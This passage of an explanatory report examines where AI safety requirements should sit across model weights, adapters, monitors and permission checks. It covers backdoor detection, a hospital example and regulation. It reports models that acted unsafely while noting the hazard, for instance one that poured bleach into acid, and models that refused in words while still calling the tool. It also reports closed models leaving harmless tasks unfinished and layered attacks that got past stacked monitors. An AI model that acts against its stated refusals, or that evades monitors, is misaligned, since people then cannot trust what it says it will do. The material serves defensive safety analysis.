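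### Can the weights alone reveal a harmful adapter?

Inspecting an adapter's weights would take much less work than testing its behaviour. In March 2026, Paul tested this approach on 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. Some were trained normally, while others were trained on pairs of answers with the preferences reversed, so that the model favoured the less harmless or less helpful answer. Using the size, shape and direction of each weight change, a simple classifier separated the normal adapters from the altered ones perfectly, though the test set contained only 11.

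The classifier's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often 24 of the models complied with harmful requests, but most of this correlation came from the difference between normal and altered adapters. The classifier detected unusual training better than it predicted harm. It gave both altered groups high scores, although adapters trained to be less harmless complied with 26.6% of harmful requests and those trained to be less helpful complied with 15.3%, compared with 11.2% for normal adapters.

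The classifier failed completely on adapters made by a different method, which inserts a chosen direction into the weights without training. It rated all of them healthier than every adapter trained on reversed preferences. The untrained adapters also produced incoherent text, so a working attack of this kind might look different.

*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation of normal adapters from ones with hidden triggers in three model families. Both studies used adapters made for the experiment. Neither shows that a scan would catch a catalogue adapter that weakens refusals by accident, or two adapters that cause harm only together. A suspicious scan is a good reason to test an adapter more thoroughly, but an adapter that passes the scan still needs the behavioural test.

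### A new environment is also a change

A model can become less safe without any change to its weights if it moves from answering questions to taking actions. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with eleven laboratory and household tasks. Each combined an ordinary instruction with a hazard in the scene, such as a request to clear away a knife when the only free space is a child's toy box. The only safe response was to decline and tell someone.

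Alt presented each task in six settings. In the first, the model advised an imagined robot in a chat, and in the second, it answered as the robot. The third replaced the written scene with an image, and the fourth asked for a complete plan of robot commands. In the last two, the model issued one command at a time and saw the result. The fifth did this through text, and the sixth used a simulated arm. Every setting included the information that revealed the hazard. If the model declined, a scripted operator pressed it up to three times without adding information about the danger.

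Across six models, the rate of hazardous actions rose from 14% in the first chat setting to 47% in the simulator. Three models with public weights accounted for the increase.

| Model | Chat about an imagined robot | Control of the simulated arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |

In 73% of unsafe episodes across all settings, the models flagged the hazard before acting. In one simulator run, DeepSeek noted in its reasoning that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas, but decided to pour anyway and mention the gas in its report.

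The three closed models showed no measurable increase as a group. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra acted unsafely in at most 10% of episodes in any setting and never gave in when the operator pressed them. However, they left 20% and 28% of harmless tasks unfinished in the two settings with step-by-step control. Claude Fable 5.2's unsafe rate ranged from 11% to 31% without a clear trend. In the step-by-step settings, it followed the hazardous instruction immediately in only 2 of 220 episodes, but gave in under pressure in 54 more.

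Alt suggests that safety training covers conversations much better than control loops, and that the closed models' developers may have trained more on agentic tasks. The experiment can't test this explanation. The increase appeared in all eleven tasks, but that is a small sample, since Alt counts each task as one data point because repeated runs of the same task are not independent.

Closed models are sometimes affected too. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), every model refused less often when it controlled a robot. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 76% and 100% of the requests in text, but on a physical robot they refused in none of 201 trials. The models and tasks differ from Alt's, which may explain the different result.

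The same gap appears in software. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that models sometimes used a tool to carry out requests they had refused in chat. In the worst case, this happened for 66% of the refused requests. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found that 33.6% of models' harmful tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. The wholesaler's assistant could likewise tell a customer it can't place an order while placing it.

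An operator who gives a chat model its first tool, or connects it to a robot, should run the full retest in the new environment. The retest should include harmless tasks and score the model's actions as well as its text.

### Tracing a failure to a layer

When a retest fails, the pattern of failures suggests where to look. Restoring the old version of one layer at a time and repeating the failed test can confirm the cause.

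| Sign after a change | Layer it points to | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals fall but return when an adapter is unloaded | Task adapter | Its effect on the core alone, in every language served |
| Loading an adapter changes nothing | Adapter file | Whether it loaded, and the size of its weight change |
| The model refuses blunt requests but misses disguised ones | Merged core | Its harm grades, and whether a probe can still detect harm |
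| The model answers dangerous questions it used to get wrong, without documents | Core | Whether later training restored the knowledge |
| It answers them only when it has documents | Permission check on the document database | Which users can retrieve the documents |
| A rule holds in short conversations but fails in long ones | System prompt | Whether repeating the rule later helps |
| False alarms rise or fall sharply, but the ranking of requests stays the same | Activation probe | The threshold, using stored harmless prompts |
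| The model refuses in words but still calls the tool | Core, with no permission check to stop the call | The model's actions in the real environment |
| A forbidden order goes through | Permission check | Other tools that reach the ordering system |
| Harm flags rise equally on harmless prompts | None; probably the test's judge | A sample of answers read by people |

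## Assigning each requirement to a layer

The knowledge used to trace a failure to a layer also helps an operator decide where to put a requirement. The order of the decisions matters because each one narrows the options for the next.

The operator first states the property precisely enough to test, such as "no prescription reaches the pharmacy without a doctor's signature" rather than "the assistant is safe with medicines." The operator then lists the changes the property must hold through, such as new adapters, a merge, a new core or an edited prompt. The operator also writes down who controls each layer, because a rule can't bind a person who can edit the layer that contains it.

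The main layer for a property should be one that can enforce it and that few of the listed changes affect. If ordinary software can test the rule, the main layer is usually a permission check. A requirement that the model lack certain knowledge has to be met in pretraining. Judgements about language need the core or a monitor. A rule for one deployment can go in the system prompt if an occasional failure is tolerable.

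Next, the operator chooses a backup in another layer that would fail for a different reason. Finally, the operator records which changes trigger a retest of either layer, and schedules regular tests for any layer that an outsider can change without notice.

### A hospital assistant

Suppose a hospital runs an assistant for patients on an 8-billion-parameter core with public weights. The core's developer filtered research on enhancing pathogens out of the pretraining data and trained the model to refuse harmful requests. The hospital has added two adapters. The triage adapter, trained on 9,000 past calls to the nurse line, grades how urgent a message is. The letters adapter, trained on 200,000 hospital letters, writes replies in plain language. The software loads one adapter at a time. The assistant can also search medical documents, open patient records and draft prescriptions.

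| Requirement | Main layer | Backup | What triggers a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pathogen-enhancement knowledge | Core, through filtered pretraining | Permission check on the document search | A new core, training on biology text, or new documents |
| Refusal of self-harm instructions | Core, through post-training | Text monitor that alerts a nurse | Any change to the weights, prompt or monitor |
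| Escalation of urgent cases | Separate classifier that reads patients' messages | Fixed rules on medical readings | A new classifier, rule, language or patient group |
| Privacy between patients | Permission check on the records | Scan of replies for other patients' details | A new tool, login system or adapter |
| No prescription without sign-off | Permission check in the pharmacy system | Daily comparison of prescriptions with signatures | A new tool or route to the pharmacy |

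The hospital can't filter a pretraining corpus, so it meets the pathogen requirement by choosing a core whose pretraining data was filtered. A narrow filter should leave knowledge of infection control intact, but one that removed medicine in general would make the assistant useless. A filtered core can still use facts from documents it is given, so the search tool excludes papers on enhancing pathogens.

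The core's refusals are the first protection against self-harm. The monitor blocks the conversation and also alerts a nurse, because blocking alone could leave a patient in crisis without help. A doctor treating an overdose may need to know a lethal dose, so the hospital can allow such questions through a separate staff login.

The triage adapter already grades urgency, but the hospital trains a separate classifier to escalate calls by paging a nurse. It does this because it expects to merge its adapters one day, and the merges that Choudhary and colleagues tested lost most of their harm grading. The adapter's grade would also be a poor backup for the classifier, because both were trained on the same 9,000 calls. If the nurse line used to underrate heart attacks without chest pain, both would probably repeat the mistake. A fixed rule that pages a nurse whenever a patient's oxygen reading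 falls below 90% doesn't depend on those calls.

To protect privacy, the software takes the patient's identity from the login and opens only that patient's record. An adapter trained on letters with real names might still store those names in its weights and reproduce them without opening any record, so the hospital removes identifying details before training. The backup scan can find another patient's name or record number, but it would miss a recognisable story that contains neither.

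The pharmacy system rejects any order without a doctor's credential, which the assistant doesn't have. The daily comparison would catch an order that arrived by a forgotten route, though possibly after the patient had taken the medicine.

### When two layers miss the same cases

Suppose the classifier and the fixed rules each miss 5% of urgent messages. The share that gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

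If two layers each miss 5% of urgent messages and their errors are independent, both will miss 0.25% of them (0.05 × 0.05). If the second layer misses 40% of what the first misses, both will miss 2% (0.05 × 0.40). With 1,000 urgent messages a year, about 20 would go unnoticed instead of two or three.

Testing each layer separately can't reveal the difference, since each misses 5% in both cases. The hospital has to run the same messages through both layers and count how many both miss. The test set has to be large, because 1,000 urgent messages would include only about 50 that the first layer misses. With so few, a measured overlap of 40% would have a margin of error of about 14 points.

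Independence also increases false alarms. If two layers each flag 1% of harmless messages and their errors are independent, together they flag almost 2%, compared with 1% if they flag exactly the same messages.

Real safeguards often share errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and text monitors tended to make different mistakes, which favours mixing the two types, but some attacks are harder for both. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Google's selected probe and its text monitor each missed 8.6% of short attacks. When another model rewrote attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and the text monitor missed 21%. Suppose half of all attacks are short and half are stories, and the two monitors' errors are independent within each type. Both would then miss 4.8% of attacks, whereas multiplying their overall miss rates (25.3% and 14.8%) would give only 3.7%.

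Buying a second language model from another company may add less independence than it seems to. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The test questions were general, so the 60% figure can't be used as an estimate of how often two safety monitors would make the same mistake.

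Attackers can also work through the layers one by one. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, protected a model with one classifier for requests and another for answers. The existing attacks they tried never succeeded on a set of requests for help with catastrophic harm, but an attack built to defeat each component in turn succeeded 71% of the time. An overlap measured on ordinary test prompts is therefore weak evidence of how the layers would perform against such an attacker.

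An update can also weaken the core's refusals and shift an activation probe's scores at the same time. The probe could still be a good backup against unusual prompts, but it is a weak one against changes to the weights. This is why the hospital uses a text monitor for self-harm requests.

### Merging the adapters, then replacing the core

The hospital now merges its adapters with equal weights to avoid switching between them. A year later, it moves to a newer core.

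| Requirement | After merging the adapters | After replacing the core |
|---|---|---|
| No pathogen-enhancement knowledge | Should hold if neither adapter was trained on the subject | Lost unless the new core has a similar filter |
| Refusal of self-harm instructions | Needs a retest and perhaps a repair | Depends on the new core's training; needs a full retest |
| Escalation of urgent cases | Classifier and rules unchanged; the model's own grades may fail | Classifier and rules unchanged |
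| Privacy between patients | Check unchanged; replies need a retest for memorised details | Check unchanged; new adapters need training text without identifying details |
| No prescription without sign-off | Check unchanged | Check unchanged; more rejected orders would suggest different behaviour |

The merge puts the grading at more risk than the refusals, because the grading is in only one adapter and the refusals are in the shared core. The letters adapter was also trained on over 20 times as many examples as the triage adapter, so its weight changes may outweigh the triage adapter's. If nurses still use the model's grades to sort their queue, the hospital should keep the adapters separate or train one adapter on both tasks.

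Replacing the core takes more work because it requires retraining both adapters and testing the self-harm monitor on the new core's answers. The urgency classifier is unaffected because it reads only what patients write.

The pathogen requirement may be impossible to restore. If the new core's developer did not filter pathogen data out of training, the hospital can train the model to refuse questions about pathogens or try to suppress the knowledge, but in the filtering experiments, suppression was easier to undo than filtering. The hospital would have to choose another core or record that it now relies on the model's disposition instead of its lack of knowledge.

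### One model with two sets of safeguards

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and another AI company made opposite decisions about where to limit hacking skills. Anthropic left the skills in the weights and put the limits outside them, so Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Both models cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic runs separate verification programmes for organisations in two fields. One training run can therefore serve both the public and vetted specialists.

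Safeguards can also reduce performance on harmless work. In the previous version, 5.1, Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents, although the two had identical weights. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a developer's blog, attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

When a safeguard intervenes, Fable can pass the request to a weaker model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no such fallback. It also says the filters are quite sensitive and may frustrate users. paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests of version 5.1 ran on the fallback model, so that model needs safety tests of its own.

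Developers can tighten or loosen outer safeguards quickly. After a jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls, Anthropic brought the model back in July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Constantin reports that when the company loosened its biology blocks in August, it kept those on virology and toxicology. But these safeguards protect the public only while Anthropic controls the weights. Someone who stole the weights would get the model's hacking skills without the classifiers.

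### Removing hacking material before publishing the weights

The Chinese company Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could not rely on outer layers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company found hacking ability rose as this training grew. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the midtraining data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, and removed both while keeping general coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company wanted to avoid publishing weights that would advance the frontier of hacking ability.

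Moonshot measured the effect by asking models to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. Each model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choice. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version 81.0%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The released model therefore kept about 83% of the improvement over K3:

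(81.0 − 33.3) / (90.5 − 33.3) = 47.7 / 57.2 ≈ 83%

The cuts came late in training and did not change K3's original pretraining, which probably limited their effect. A model also learns much of what an attacker needs from general coding practice.

The loss in ordinary coding ability looks small. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, just below Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%, but measuring the loss properly would require the uncut version's score on the same test. Security teams also lose some help, because they use the same skills to find flaws in their own software.

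In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the published model on three simulated company networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards disabled, while Kimi ran as released and refused nothing. A successful attack cost about $42. NIST, the US standards agency, had published earlier tests in which Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Moonshot had reduced what the model could do, but the tests found no tendency to refuse such work.

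Anthropic's placement makes performance somewhat worse for its users, but the company can correct mistakes within weeks. Moonshot's reduction stays with every copy of the weights, but it is modest, and the company can't recall copies people already downloaded.

### Who is responsible after a modification

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document how they trained the model, among other things. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, the Act's preamble limits their duties to the modification. For example, they would add information about it to the existing documentation.

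The hospital's adapters are far below that line. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. If the developer trained the core on 15 trillion tokens and the hospital trained its adapters on 100 million, then

original training: 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

one third of that: 2.4 × 10²³ operations

the adapters: 6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

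Training the adapters takes about one fifty-thousandth of the compute that would make the hospital a model provider. But even fine-tuning this small, on harmless data, can weaken refusals considerably, so compute is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety.

The hospital may still be responsible for the finished system, because the escalation feature could well count as emergency patient triage. The Act classes systems for such triage as high-risk, and an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on a provider's duties for it.

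The hospital may also struggle to get the information it needs. The Act normally requires model providers to give technical documentation to organisations that build on their models, but it exempts models under free and open-source licences unless they pose systemic risk. The Act uses that term for the dangers of the most capable models. A hospital that relies on a pretraining filter should therefore check what the developer has published about the filter before choosing the core.

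### Safety in the model or in the surrounding system

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that a model often lacks the context that makes a request dangerous. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the harmful part may be a link added later. A toxicologist and a patient in crisis could ask the hospital's assistant the same question about a lethal dose, but the login system can identify which of them is asking. Fable and Mythos apply this idea commercially, offering the same skills with different limits for different users.

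A surrounding system protects only the deployments that use it. Even in those deployments, permission checks don't stop harmful text, and the monitors that read it may share blind spots.

Supporters of placing safety mainly in the model can point out that trained behaviour stays with the weights wherever they are used. It can also carry over to situations the training did not target, such as the blackmail scenario in the tests by Kutasov and colleagues.

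However, trained behaviour can change after a few conflicting examples, as Baines and colleagues found, or in a new environment, as in Alt's robot tests. An operator can't inspect the weights to confirm that a disposition will hold, the way a programmer can inspect an order limit.

Much of the disagreement stems from differences in who runs the weights. A provider that hosts its model can enforce outer safeguards on every user, whereas a developer that publishes the weights can rely only on safeguards built into them. The evidence from Kimi suggests that those may do little to prevent the model's use for hacking, so the developer's remaining option is to choose when to release it. According to Maier, Moonshot argues that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. In July, AISI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months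 in hacking ability. Defenders have about that long to prepare before similar skills become available without enforceable safeguards.
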